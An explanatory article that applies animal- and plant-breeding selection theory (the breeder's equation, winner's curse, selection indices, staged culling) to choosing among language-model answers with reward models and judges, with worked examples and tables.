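# Selecting AI outputs on several imperfect reward signals: what breeding theory says about combined scores and staged filters

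## How selection on a noisy score improves true quality

Animal and plant breeders choose the parents of the next generation for a quality they cannot observe directly, so they rely on measurements related to it. A dairy breeder, for example, wants bulls whose daughters will be good milk producers. Bulls produce no milk themselves, so the breeder uses the records of a bull's daughters and other relatives. The review *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* (2011) points out that under the traditional methods, nobody knows an animal's true genetic merit. The breeder has only an estimate, which improves as more daughters start producing milk.

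Many AI systems now face the same problem when they choose among a language model's answers. The model can write many different answers to one prompt because it picks each word partly at random, and a second program can score them so that the system returns only the highest-scoring one. Often the scorer is a reward model, which developers train to give any answer a number, usually using people's choices between pairs of answers. It can also be a general language model acting as a judge, or an automatic test such as a suite of checks on a piece of code. All of these scores are imperfect measures of the quality the user cares about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines a true reward that nobody observes and a proxy, fitted to comparisons, that stands in for it.

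The simplest procedure is best-of-n, in which the system draws n answers from a model, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* that the model's weights don't change. Reranking is the broader term for sorting finished answers by score, sometimes in several steps. In CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, a model writes ten candidate edits to a codebase. The system narrows these to three using tests written by the same model, then picks one in a further step. Some developers score each answer with several reward models, called a reward-model ensemble, and use the mean or minimum score.

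Since the 1930s, breeders have studied how to select on several traits at once. *Multiple Trait Selection* (Beavis and Lamkey, 2016) lists the main options. A breeder can combine all the traits into one index, select on different traits at different stages, or set a minimum level for each trait and discard every individual that falls below any of them. Comparing these options first requires knowing how much selection on a single noisy score can achieve, which breeders calculate with a short formula.

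### The breeder's equation

Each candidate has a true quality Q and a score S. Across the candidates, Q has standard deviation σ, S has standard deviation s, and the correlation between Q and S is r. Breeders call r the accuracy of selection.

Suppose that the average true quality of candidates with a given score rises along a straight line as the score rises. This is so when Q and S jointly follow a normal distribution. Ordinary regression gives the slope of the line as r × σ / s. Selection, for its part, raises the average score. The selection intensity i expresses that rise in standard deviations of the score, so the chosen candidates score i × s above the average of all candidates. Multiplying the rise in score by the slope makes s cancel:

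**gain in true quality = i × r × σ**

Course notes from the University of New England derive the equation this way, on the condition that the score is linearly related to the true value. Breeders still use the equation for planning. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits* (2025) applies it to dairy sheep, with 30 candidate rams in Greece and 600 in France.

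Intensity depends on how many candidates the selector can reject, accuracy depends on the measurement, and the spread σ depends on the candidates themselves. If a model gives sixteen equally good answers to an easy question, no scorer can do better than picking one at random.

Accuracy has a simple expression when the score is the true quality plus an independent error of variance v. The score's variance is then σ² + v, its covariance with Q is σ², and

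**r² = σ² / (σ² + v)**

This squared accuracy is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between candidates. When the score is an animal's own record on a single trait, breeders call this share heritability. The accuracy of such a record is therefore the square root of heritability (University of Washington lecture notes, 2023), so a trait with heritability 0.25 gives an accuracy of 0.5.

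Textbooks often give the equation in a more direct form. In Iowa State University's *Selection Response*, the response equals heritability times the raw amount by which the chosen parents' measurements exceed the average. The two forms agree when the score is quality plus independent error. The indirect form is more useful for AI because it uses a correlation, which doesn't depend on the score's units. A reward model's output has arbitrary units, and there is often no reason to treat it as quality plus noise on the same scale.

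### How slowly intensity grows

Breeders with large herds determine selection intensity from the fraction of animals they keep. The University of Washington lecture gives intensities of 0.80 for keeping the best half, 2.06 for the best twentieth and 2.67 for the best hundredth, assuming an unlimited population. Best-of-n keeps one candidate from a small group, and its intensity is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is lower than the unlimited-population figure for the same fraction. For the best of 20, the intensity is 1.87 rather than 2.06, according to a University of Washington table of normal order statistics.

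The same table gives an intensity of 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Each doubling adds less than the one before. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula for larger numbers of candidates, which gives about 2.34 for 64 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from sixteen candidates to a thousand takes more than sixty times as much sampling but does not quite double the intensity.

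Papers on reward models often write the expected maximum of n candidates as √(2 ln n). This expression grows at the right rate for very large n, but it is inaccurate at commonly used sizes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

Some indirect evidence supports modelling real rewards as normal draws. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, then used them for best-of-n selection among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gain they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their model of independent normal rewards predicts. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the result is consistent with the normal model but does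 not rule out alternatives.

### Two signals

Suppose, for example, that true quality has variance 1 among the answers to a prompt, and that there are two reward signals. Signal A is cheap and has error variance 3, while signal B is expensive and has error variance 1. Both errors are normally distributed and independent of quality and of each other.

The score on A then has variance 4, reliability 1/4 and accuracy 0.50. The score on B has variance 2, reliability 1/2 and accuracy 0.71. Since σ is 1, the gain in standard deviations of true quality is intensity times accuracy.

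| Candidates | Intensity (gain from a perfect score) | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.82 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.29 |

Choosing the best of 16 candidates gains 0.88 in true quality when they are scored on A and 1.25 when they are scored on B. Gaining 1.25 with A alone would require a selection intensity of 2.5, which takes close to 100 candidates. B's greater accuracy is therefore worth about six times as many candidates scored on A. Whether B is the better choice depends on the resources it needs compared with generating another answer and scoring it on A.

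Repeating a measurement can also raise accuracy. The plant-breeding review *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* (2021) lists more replication of field trials as one way to do this. In the example, the average of three independent readings of A has error variance 1, the same as a single reading of B. The readings must be independent because averaging does not reduce an error that all three share.

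The gains in the table are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the answer that scores highest on A owes a good deal of its score to luck, and under the normal model about one in six best-of-16 winners is worse than a typical answer from the same AI model. A person who asks one question and gets one answer can't average out that bad luck the way breeders do when they use a dozen rams at once.

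### Accuracy among answers to the same prompt

The correlation in the equation has to be measured among candidates that compete with each other. In best-of-n, those are answers to the same prompt, so the common practice of pooling answers across prompts gives the wrong correlation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across the whole collection, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement arose because the judge and the reference both rated answers to some prompts higher than answers to others, which doesn't help choose among four answers to one prompt.

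Dairy breeders face a similar problem. Cows on well-run farms give more milk regardless of their genes, so breeders adjust milk records for such effects before ranking animals.

Landesberg also measured recovery, the gain from the judge's choices as a share of the gain from perfect choices. The breeder's equation makes a prediction about this number. Intensity and spread are the same for both selectors, so they cancel and the share should equal the within-prompt accuracy. Landesberg does not draw the connection, but on a shared sample of 500 prompts the results for five judges come close to it:

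| Judge | Within-prompt correlation | Share of perfect gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 19% |

Newer models have overtaken all five, but this does not affect the relation between the columns. The fit is worse elsewhere in the same paper. In the 5,000-prompt benchmark, the judge recovered 21%, compared with the 27% expected from its correlation. It used only about twenty distinct scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied, so many of its choices were random. On 300 prompts from RewardBench2, a test set for reward models, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, the correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2%. Recovery also depends on the shape of the two distributions, so the linear, normal model seems best treated as a first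 estimate that a developer should check on the task at hand. The reference labels are also imperfect measures of true quality, so even the good fit applies only to quality as those labels measure it.

### The winner's curse

The top candidate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because error raised its score. Its score therefore overstates its quality, an effect called the winner's curse, even if scores are right on average across all candidates.

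In the example, the winner of sixteen on signal A scores 1.77 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation on A is 2, so its score is 3.53 above the average. Its true quality is only 0.88 above the average, and the remaining 2.65 is error. On signal B, the winner scores 2.50 above the average, of which 1.25 is true quality and 1.25 is error. Hu and Tang give a general expression for this error when errors are independent, which in the notation used here is (1 − r²) × i × s. Their experiments with language models agree with the theory on average.

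The formula implies that the overstatement grows with the number of candidates in the same proportion as the gain in quality. With 1,000 answers scored on A, the winner's score is 6.5 above the average, but its quality is only 1.6 above. A developer who watches only the scores will therefore overestimate progress by a factor of four. Under these assumptions, the winner's curse is still no reason to avoid selecting, because the highest-scoring candidate has the highest expected quality, and that quality rises with n.

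The remedy is to multiply each candidate's lead over the average by the reliability of its score. For the winner on A, this gives 3.53 × 0.25 = 0.88. If every candidate has the same kind of score, this shrinkage changes the forecasts but not the ranking. It can change the ranking when the scores differ in reliability. For example, an answer 3 above the average on A has an expected quality of 0.75, which is lower than the 1.0 expected of an answer 2 above the average on B, whose reliability is 0.5.

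*Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that writers on experiments use "winner's curse" for more than one quantity. One is the gap just described, between the selected option's estimate and its own true value. Another is the gap between the best estimate and the value of the truly best option, which for signal A is 3.53 − 1.77, or 1.77 again after rounding. Regret is a third quantity, the quality lost by failing to pick the truly best candidate. For best-of-16, it is 0.88 on A and 0.52 on B. Shrinking the winner's score corrects the overstatement but doesn't reduce regret, which requires choosing a better candidate.

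### One quality or several

Signals A and B both measure the same thing. Many AI systems use signals like these, for instance when three reward models all estimate whether a proof is correct. If the signals disagree, at least one is wrong, and the task is to combine them into the most accurate estimate, as the breeders' optimal index does.

In other cases, each signal measures a different quality. One reward model may score how helpful an answer is and another how safe it is, much as a breeder records milk yield and fertility. Even error-free signals could disagree, because a very helpful answer can be risky. Breeders handle this by defining the goal as a weighted sum. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) describes net genetic merit as a combination of the breeding values of several traits, each multiplied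 by its economic value. Net genetic merit cannot be observed, and breeders have to choose the weights because measurement cannot determine them.

It matters whether the signals measure one quality or several, because selecting for one quality also changes any others correlated with it. Suppose signal B measures helpfulness with an accuracy of 0.71, and helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.3 among the answers to a prompt. As a measure of safety, B then has an accuracy of −0.21. Picking the best of 16 answers by B raises helpfulness by 1.25 standard deviations and lowers safety by 0.37, and a developer who tracks only helpfulness will not notice the loss. When all the signals measure the same quality, there is no such hidden loss, and dropping one only reduces accuracy.

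Real systems mix the two cases. Two reward models meant to score "overall quality" may have learned somewhat different definitions of it from different people. In that case, their scores differ partly because of error and partly because of different goals.

### What carries over from breeding

| Breeding | Selection among AI answers |
|---|---|
| Animal or plant variety | Candidate answer |
| Net genetic merit | True quality |
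| Measured trait | Reward signal |
| Heritability | Reliability of one signal |
| Accuracy of selection | Correlation of score and true quality within a prompt |
| Selection index | Combined index |
| Multistage selection | Staged selection |
| Independent culling levels | Minimum standards |
| Inheritance, generation interval | No counterpart in reranking |

The last row marks the largest difference. A breeder selects parents to get good offspring, but a parent passes on only half its genes, and some useful gene combinations break up on the way. The σ in a breeder's version of the equation therefore covers only the part of genetic merit that offspring inherit predictably. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) shows how the Price equation, a general accounting identity from evolutionary theory, divides any change in a population's average into a term for selection and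 a term for everything that happens between ancestor and descendant. George Price meant his equation to cover "selection in general". In reranking, the second term is zero because the user receives the winning answer unchanged.

So the part of breeding theory about selection applies directly to reranking, but the part about heredity does not. Reranking delivers its full gain immediately, but the gain does not accumulate, because the same model answers the next prompt with the same average quality. Breeders divide the gain by the years between generations and can speed up progress by shortening that interval, which has no equivalent in a single round of reranking. Heredity becomes relevant when developers train a model on its own selected answers, because something then passes from one round to the next.

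The other difference is the supply of candidates. The sheep breeders in Greece had only 30 rams to choose from, whereas a language model can keep producing answers from the same distribution for as long as someone pays for the computing time. A developer can therefore pay to raise the intensity of selection, which a breeder largely has to accept. When the errors are normal and independent of true quality, as Gui and colleagues show, raising the intensity never hurts on average, although the gain grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n, the number of answers. If the errors instead vary most among the worst answers, even normal errors can make best-of-n do worse than a random pick once n is large. Breeders seldom select one animal in ten thousand on a single record, so their experience is little guide to how a score behaves at that extreme.

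## The case for one combined index

A breeder who records several traits can add them into one score and select on that. H. Fairfield Smith worked out how to do this for plants in 1936 and L. N. Hazel did the same for livestock in 1943, so breeders call the result the Smith–Hazel index. Hazel and Jay Lush had already made the practical argument in 1942 that a combined score lets great merit in one trait offset a slight defect in another. A sheep breeder who sets a separate minimum for every trait will reject a ewe with a superb fleece because she is a kilogram too light, but keep a ewe that barely passes on both traits. A combined score can rank the first ewe above the second.

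This argument doesn't settle how much fleece should make up for a missing kilogram. Smith and Hazel showed how to calculate that exchange rate.

### Deriving the weights

An index of two signals, A and B, is the weighted sum a × A + b × B. In the breeder's equation, the accuracy of this index times σ equals the covariance between the index and true quality, divided by the standard deviation of the index. The intensity doesn't depend on the weights, so the best weights maximize this ratio.

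Doubling both weights doubles the covariance and the standard deviation and leaves the ratio alone, so only the proportion between a and b matters. At the best proportion, a tiny change in either weight must change the covariance and the standard deviation by the same percentage, because otherwise a further adjustment would raise the ratio. A line of calculus turns this into a condition on covariances. The index must covary with each signal in proportion to how true quality covaries with that signal. Setting the constant of proportionality to 1 gives one equation per signal:

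**a × var(A) + b × cov(A, B) = cov(A, Q)**

**a × cov(A, B) + b × var(B) = cov(B, Q)**

More signals add more equations of the same form. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, writes them all at once with matrices. Let V be the table of the signals' variances and covariances with each other, and let m be the list of their covariances with true quality. Then

**weights = V⁻¹ m**

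**gain = i × √(mᵀ V⁻¹ m)**

The list m gives more weight to signals that track quality. The inverse of V corrects for overlap between signals, so two that nearly duplicate each other share the weight that either would have alone.

*The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) lists what breeders must know to solve the equations: each trait's relative economic value, standard deviation, and heritability, and the measured and genetic correlations between each pair of traits. For five traits this comes to 35 numbers. Five reward models that all estimate one quality need only 20, because there are no economic values to set and no separate genetic correlations. A developer can compute 15 of the 20 (the variances of the scores and their covariances with each other) from the scores alone. The other five, the covariances of the scores with true quality, require answers that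 someone has checked, and any error in these covariances carries over into the weights.

### Combining signals A and B

In the earlier example, scores on A have variance 4 and scores on B have variance 2. The two signals share only true quality, which has variance 1, so their covariance with each other and with true quality is 1. The equations become 4a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, which give a = 1/7 and b = 3/7.

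So B should get three times the weight of A, because B's error variance is 1 and A's is 3. In general, when signals measure the same quality on the same scale with independent errors, each signal's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance.

The weights add up to 4/7 rather than 1 because the index already includes the shrinkage that corrects the winner's curse. Two answers illustrate Hazel and Lush's argument. The first scores 1 above the average on both signals, so its expected true quality is 0.57 above the average. The second scores 1 below the average on A and 3 above on B, so its expected quality is (−1 + 9)/7, or 1.14, above the average, twice as far as the first. A filter that required at least an average score on A would reject the second answer and keep the first.

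The index has an accuracy of √(4/7), or about 0.76. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the index gains about 1.34 in true quality, compared with 1.25 for B alone and 0.88 for A alone. Matching the index with B alone would take about 21 answers, so for a developer who already scores 16 answers on B, adding A helps about as much as drawing five more answers and scoring them on B. This modest gain is typical of adding a weak signal to a stronger one that measures the same thing.

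### Why no other rule does better on average

The derivation finds the best weighted sum, but another kind of rule might do better. In 1951, the statistician William Cochran proved that, of all rules that keep a fixed fraction of the candidates, the one that gives the highest average quality is to keep those with the highest expected true quality given all the signals.

The proof uses a swapping argument. Let e be a candidate's expected true quality given its signals. A rule that uses only the signals cannot separate candidates whose signals are identical, so the average true quality of the candidates it keeps equals their average e. Suppose the selector must keep a tenth of the candidates and keeps the tenth with the highest e. Any other rule that keeps a tenth must replace some of that group with an equal number of candidates from outside it. No replacement has a higher e than any candidate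 it replaces, so the swap can't raise the average e or, therefore, the average true quality.

This argument does not require a normal distribution or a straight-line relation between scores and quality. It also applies to best-of-n, where the system keeps exactly one answer per prompt. The expected quality of the chosen answer cannot exceed the highest e among the n answers, whatever rule picks it.

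When the signals and true quality are jointly normal, e is a weighted sum of the signals with weights V⁻¹ m, and Cochran's best rule is the Smith–Hazel index. In other cases, e may not be a weighted sum. Suppose a program that doesn't compile is worthless to the user, however elegant a language-model judge finds it. Its expected quality is then zero, so selecting on expected quality rejects it, just as a minimum standard would. A weighted sum of the compile check and the judge's score would only approximate this rule. The theorem therefore supports combining all the information into one number, but it supports using a weighted sum only where e is roughly linear in the signals.

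Under normality, Finney's formula gives the gain from a set of minimum standards as the survivors' average lead on each signal, multiplied by that signal's index weight and summed across signals. This sum is the survivors' average index score. Whichever method the breeder uses, the gain in true quality equals the average index score of the chosen candidates, so choosing the candidates with the highest index scores maximizes it.

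The theorem is a limited guide to practice because it compares rules that have the same signals for every candidate, which leaves out any money a selector could save by measuring fewer signals. It also assumes that the expected quality is known, but a selector has to estimate it.

### How large the advantage is

The index always does at least as well as simpler methods, but whether it is worth the trouble depends on how much better it does. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, calculated its advantage over two of them. The first was a set of minimum standards, with thresholds chosen to give the largest possible gain, and the second was tandem selection, in which the breeder works on one trait at a time over the generations.

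Young reduced each trait to a single number for its importance: economic weight times heritability times standard deviation. For uncorrelated traits, the index's lead over minimum standards depends only on how many traits there are, the ratio of their importances and the share of animals kept. With two traits, the lead in genetic gain is as follows:

| Importance of the two traits | 80% kept | 50% kept | 20% kept | 10% kept | 5% kept |
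|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 19% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 : 1 | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 : 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 : 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Best-of-16 keeps about 6% of the answers, so the right-hand column is the closest guide to reranking.

The index's lead over minimum standards shrinks as selection becomes stricter. An index of two equal, uncorrelated traits applies 1/√2 of the full intensity, or 71%, to each trait, no matter how many animals the breeder keeps. Minimum standards apply a smaller share, which depends on how many are kept. To keep 5% overall, a breeder has to let 22% pass on each trait, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. The intensity on each trait is then 1.34, which is 65% of the 2.06 available for keeping the best 5% on one score. To keep 80% overall, the breeder has to let 89% pass on each trait, and the share falls to just under 60%.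 The share is higher under strict selection because intensity grows slowly at that end of the scale, so relaxing a strict threshold reduces intensity relatively little.

The index's advantage over separate standards grows with the number of traits, as Hazel and Lush had already found. Finney's formula gives the size of that advantage for equal, uncorrelated traits. If there are ten such traits and the breeder keeps 5% of the animals, each standard has to be lax enough for 74% to pass. The index then gains about 49% more than the separate standards. A pipeline with ten separate pass marks, each for a different quality, would have the same disadvantage.

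Unequal importance has the opposite effect, because the index's gain depends on the square of each trait's importance. If one trait matters three times as much as the other, the gain from the index is proportional to √(9 + 1), or 3.16, while selecting on the major trait alone gives 3. Even perfect use of the minor trait therefore adds only 5%. The best minimum standards also exclude few animals on the minor trait. With 20% kept overall, Young's optimal thresholds pass 22% of animals on the major trait and 91% on the minor one. When the major trait matters four times as much, the optimal standard on the minor trait passes every animal.

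By the same arithmetic, a combined index yields 41% more total gain than selecting on a single trait when there are two equal, uncorrelated traits, and 73% more when there are three, at any selection intensity. A developer who selects on only one of several equally useful, unrelated signals misses this extra gain.

Correlation between the measurements matters even more than intensity. Young's results for two equally important traits, each with a heritability of 0.6, are:

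| Correlation between the measurements | Index's lead, 10% kept | Index's lead, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 22% | 43% |
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| +0.3 | 7% | 9% |
| +0.5 | 3% | 5% |

When the correlation is positive, an animal that does well on one trait tends to do well on the other. Most of the animals with the highest totals also clear both thresholds, so the two methods choose nearly the same ones. When the correlation is negative, few animals are good at both traits, so the breeder has to set both thresholds low to keep enough animals, and most of those that pass are mediocre on both. The animals with the highest totals often have one outstanding trait, and many of these fail the threshold for the other.

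Once one trait is twice as important as the other, the correlations make much less difference, and the index's lead stays between 0 and 9%. The 9% comes from a case where the major trait has twice the economic value of the minor one, the measurements correlate at +0.5, and the genetic values correlate at −0.4. The equations then give a weight of 1.2 on the major trait and −0.48 on the minor one, so the best index subtracts the minor trait even though its economic value is positive. An animal with a high reading on the minor trait probably had a favourable environment, which will have inflated its reading on the major trait too. Subtracting part of the minor reading helps correct for this. The best a breeder could do here with minimum standards was to set none on the minor trait.

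Breeders also use this kind of correction deliberately, an application that Young credits to Hazel. A measurement with no economic value and no genetic link to the target can still improve selection if it correlates with the error in measuring the target. If the correlation between the two measurements is ρ, the gain is multiplied by 1/√(1 − ρ²), a 15% increase when ρ is 0.5. For example, a reward model's scores might correlate with length at 0.5 among answers to the same prompt, even though length has nothing to do with quality. Subtracting the right multiple of length from the score would then raise the gain by 15%.

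Young concluded that the index was never worse than minimum standards and sometimes no better, and that the choice of method mattered mainly when the traits were about equally important. Even for two equally important, negatively correlated traits, Young thought minimum standards might be more appropriate under intense selection because they are simpler to use.

### Several reward models for one quality

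Young's calculations concern traits that each have their own genetic value and economic weight. Several reward models that all estimate one quality don't fit this description, because they don't measure separate traits. Finney's version of the formulas covers them too, because economic weights and genetic correlations affect the gain only through m, the covariance of each signal with overall merit. A signal can have a high covariance because it measures one valuable component of merit or because it is a noisy measure of merit as a whole, and the index weights and the gain are the same in either case.

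Young's measure of importance then becomes a signal's covariance with true quality divided by the signal's standard deviation. This equals the signal's accuracy times σ. For example, if one reward model has an accuracy of 0.6 and another has an accuracy of 0.2, the ratio of their importance is three to one.

However, two reward models that estimate the same quality must be correlated if both are reasonably accurate. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is the product of their accuracies. Two models with accuracies of 0.71 therefore correlate at 0.5, and by Young's figures, the advantage of a combined index over well-chosen thresholds is then only 3 to 5%. With accuracies of 0.55, they correlate at 0.3 and the advantage is 7 to 9%. A developer who requires answers to pass a threshold on each model loses little quality, provided the thresholds are close to the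 best ones.

The result changes when the signals measure different qualities that tend to conflict. If helpfulness and safety scores correlate at −0.5 among the answers to a prompt, and both matter equally, separate thresholds give up a large part of the possible gain in their sum. This comparison assumes the developer wants the largest sum. Finney noted that minimum standards may compare better when the aim is to keep a trait from falling below a limit.

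### When a plain average is the best index

Averaging the scores of a reward-model ensemble is index selection with equal weights. These weights are optimal when, for every signal, the sum of its variance and its covariances with the other signals is the same multiple of its covariance with true quality. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the signals to be interchangeable, with equal variances, equal correlations with each other and equal accuracies. An ensemble made by training the same reward model several times from different random starting points should come close, because the developer has no reason to expect any one copy to be better than the rest.

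Signals A and B are not interchangeable. Averaging their raw scores gives an accuracy of 0.71, the same as using B alone, because the noise from A exactly cancels the information it adds.

A raw average does poorly partly because it gives more influence to the signal with the larger spread, and A's spread is larger because it contains more error. Dividing each score by its standard deviation before averaging raises the accuracy to 0.73 and the best-of-16 gain to about 1.30. This achieves roughly half the improvement over B alone that the optimal weights would give, and it requires no checked answers.

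Scaling matters even more when the signals come from different sources and use different units. If A's developer had reported scores ten times as large, A would carry the same information, but the raw average of A and B would have an accuracy of only 0.54, hardly better than A alone.

### Tests on beetles, simulated crops and cucumbers

The formulas assume normal distributions and known covariances, which real populations may not have. Campo and Rodriguez (1986), in *Experimental comparison of methods for simultaneous selection of two correlated traits*, compared index selection with minimum standards in *Tribolium* flour beetles, which are convenient for such tests because they breed within weeks. The test was replicated and ran for a single generation. Replication is necessary because Young's figures for two traits imply a difference of perhaps a few percent under strong selection, which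 chance variation between groups of beetles could easily hide. Limiting the test to one generation keeps it close to the theory because, as Finney pointed out, any round of selection reduces the genetic variances and changes the covariances, which makes the original weights less accurate.

Computer simulation can follow selection for much longer. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* compares three indices after 30 simulated years of breeding for higher grain yield, less chalky grain and stable plant height. The three were the Smith–Hazel index, the Pesek–Baker index (which uses the breeder's desired gain in each trait instead of an economic weight) and an empirical index. The Smith–Hazel index reduced chalkiness the most, to about −2.8 on the simulation's scale, compared with −2.3 for Pesek–Baker and −1.7 for the empirical index. Its yield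 was 9.6, slightly below Pesek–Baker's 9.8. But it also produced the tallest plants, with height at about 6.0 compared with 4.2 and 3.1 for the other two, although the aim was to hold height steady.

Such drift can occur because an index lets one trait offset another. Young gives a similar example from Merino sheep, where selecting on an index of fleece weight and the number of crimps in the wool would be expected to reduce crimp over the generations. Breeders who want to prevent this can build an index that holds one trait constant while improving another. This is still a single combined score, with weights that reflect the restriction.

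Cucumber breeders at North Carolina State University tested several indices on field data in 1984. They used an elite population bred from eight good varieties and lines, a second population with a medium range of ancestors, and a third with a very wide range. They grew 216 families from each population, with two replicate plots in each of two seasons, and recorded eight traits covering yield and fruit quality. They used each index to choose the best 22 families and compared these with the population average. Besides the Smith–Hazel index, they tried simpler ones that need no estimates of genetic covariance. One divides each trait by its standard deviation and adds the results. Another adds each family's ranks on the traits.

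The table gives the chosen families' lead in marketable yield, using the versions of these indices built from five traits:

| Population | Smith–Hazel index | Sum of traits divided by their standard deviations | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | −94% | +31% | +28% |
| Medium range | +33% | +39% | +29% |
| Wide range | +38% | +40% | +34% |

In the elite population, the theoretically optimal index chose families with almost no marketable fruit. Its ranking of the families was nearly the reverse of the ranking from the breeding programme's usual index (correlation −0.96). The breeders suspected that some of the traits overlapped too much. They doubted that poor covariance estimates were the cause, since the estimates had been satisfactory in the other two populations. When signals nearly duplicate each other, small errors in V can produce large and even negative weights.

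The experiment is a weaker test than its size suggests. The breeders judged each index by the same field records they had used to select the families, and they did not grow offspring to see how much of the selected families' lead was genetic. They also left minimum standards out of the comparison, so the trial can help show how to build an index but not whether to use one. The results favour simple weights. In the medium and wide populations, where the Smith–Hazel index worked, the sum of standardized traits ranked the families almost exactly as that index did (correlations of 0.95 and 0.96). The sum also chose high-yielding families in the elite population.

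## The case for selecting in stages

The cucumber breeders recorded eight traits on all 648 families before rejecting any. A selector who already has every signal for every candidate can do no better than the combined index. But measurements cost money, and most of that money goes on candidates that will be rejected. In staged selection, the selector spends less on these by taking a cheap or rough measurement of every candidate, discarding the weakest, and paying for further measurements only on the rest.

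Plant breeders routinely select in stages. According to *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* (2018), a typical programme first screens many plants imprecisely, then tests fewer more precisely in each later round. Cost also helps explain why breeders still judge traits one at a time even though theory favours the index. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement* (2021) notes that plant breeders often cannot obtain, or cannot afford, records of every trait on large numbers of plants.

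### Cochran's formula for two stages

Cochran's 1951 paper on selection also gives the expected gain from two stages. A candidate survives if its first score is above a cut-off h and its final score is above a cut-off k. Both cut-offs are in standard deviations above the average of all the original candidates. The two scores have accuracies r₁ and r₂, also among all the original candidates, and P is the fraction that passes both cuts. If the scores and true quality are jointly normal, then

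**gain = σ × [r₁ × z(h) × T₁ + r₂ × z(k) × T₂] / P**

Here z(h) is the height of the standard normal curve at h, which reflects how many candidates lie close to that cut-off. T₁ is the share of candidates exactly at the first cut-off that would pass the second, and T₂ is the share of candidates exactly at the second cut-off that passed the first. Both depend on the correlation ρ between the two scores:

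**T₁ = 1 − Φ((k − ρh) / √(1 − ρ²))**

**T₂ = 1 − Φ((h − ρk) / √(1 − ρ²))**

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x.

Each of the two terms in the gain is one cut's contribution, scaled down by T₁ or T₂ to allow for the other cut. If k is so low that every candidate passes the second cut, T₁ is 1 and z(k) is 0, so the gain is σ × r₁ × z(h) / P. This is the breeder's equation again, because z(h) / P is the selection intensity for keeping a fraction P.

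### A budget of 480 judge calls

One of Cochran's examples fits a language-model judge with a limited number of calls. Suppose a developer has 240 answers to a prompt, wants to keep the best 10, and can call the judge 480 times. Each call returns the answer's true quality plus a fresh random error, whose variance is three times that of true quality, as it was for signal A.

The developer could judge every answer twice and average the two scores. The average has error variance 1.5, so its reliability is 0.4 and its accuracy is 0.63. Keeping 10 of 240 answers gives an intensity of 2.14, so the gain is 1.352 standard deviations of true quality.

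Alternatively, the developer could judge every answer once, keep the best 40, and judge each survivor six more times. This also takes 480 calls. Each survivor's final score is the average of its seven calls and has an accuracy of 0.84. In Cochran's formula, the first cut-off is 0.97 and the second is 1.46. The two terms contribute about 0.4 and 1.25, and Cochran puts the total at 1.649. The staged plan therefore gains 22% more from the same number of calls.

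The staged plan does better because it uses fewer calls on answers that end up rejected. When the developer judges every answer twice, the 230 rejected answers take up 460 of the 480 calls. In the staged plan, the first 200 answers rejected take up only 200 calls, which leaves seven for each of the other 40.

The next table extends the comparison to other noise levels. The figures with three decimals are Cochran's, and the others follow from the formula.

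| Answers kept after one call | Further calls on each | Error variance equal to true variance | Error variance 3 times true variance | Error variance 15 times true variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 | 1 | 1.745 | 1.352 | 0.733 |
| 60 | 4 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.947 | 1.649 | 1.035 |
| 30 | 8 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.03 |

The staged plan's lead over judging all 240 answers twice rises from 12% with the least noise to 41% with the most. The 41% somewhat overstates the benefit of staging, because judging all 240 answers twice is a poor single-stage plan when the judge is very noisy. Drawing only 60 answers and judging each eight times would gain 0.88 instead of 0.733. At the middle noise level, judging 120 answers four times each would gain 1.39. The staged plan still leads these better single-stage plans by 17% at the highest noise level and 19% at the middle one.

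### Why the exact cut-off matters little

Keeping 40 of the 240 answers, or one in six, is at or near the best choice in all three columns. When the judge is noisier, a single call rejects more good answers by mistake, which favours keeping more answers at the first cut. But each survivor also needs more calls before the developer can tell good from bad, which favours keeping fewer. These two effects roughly cancel over this range.

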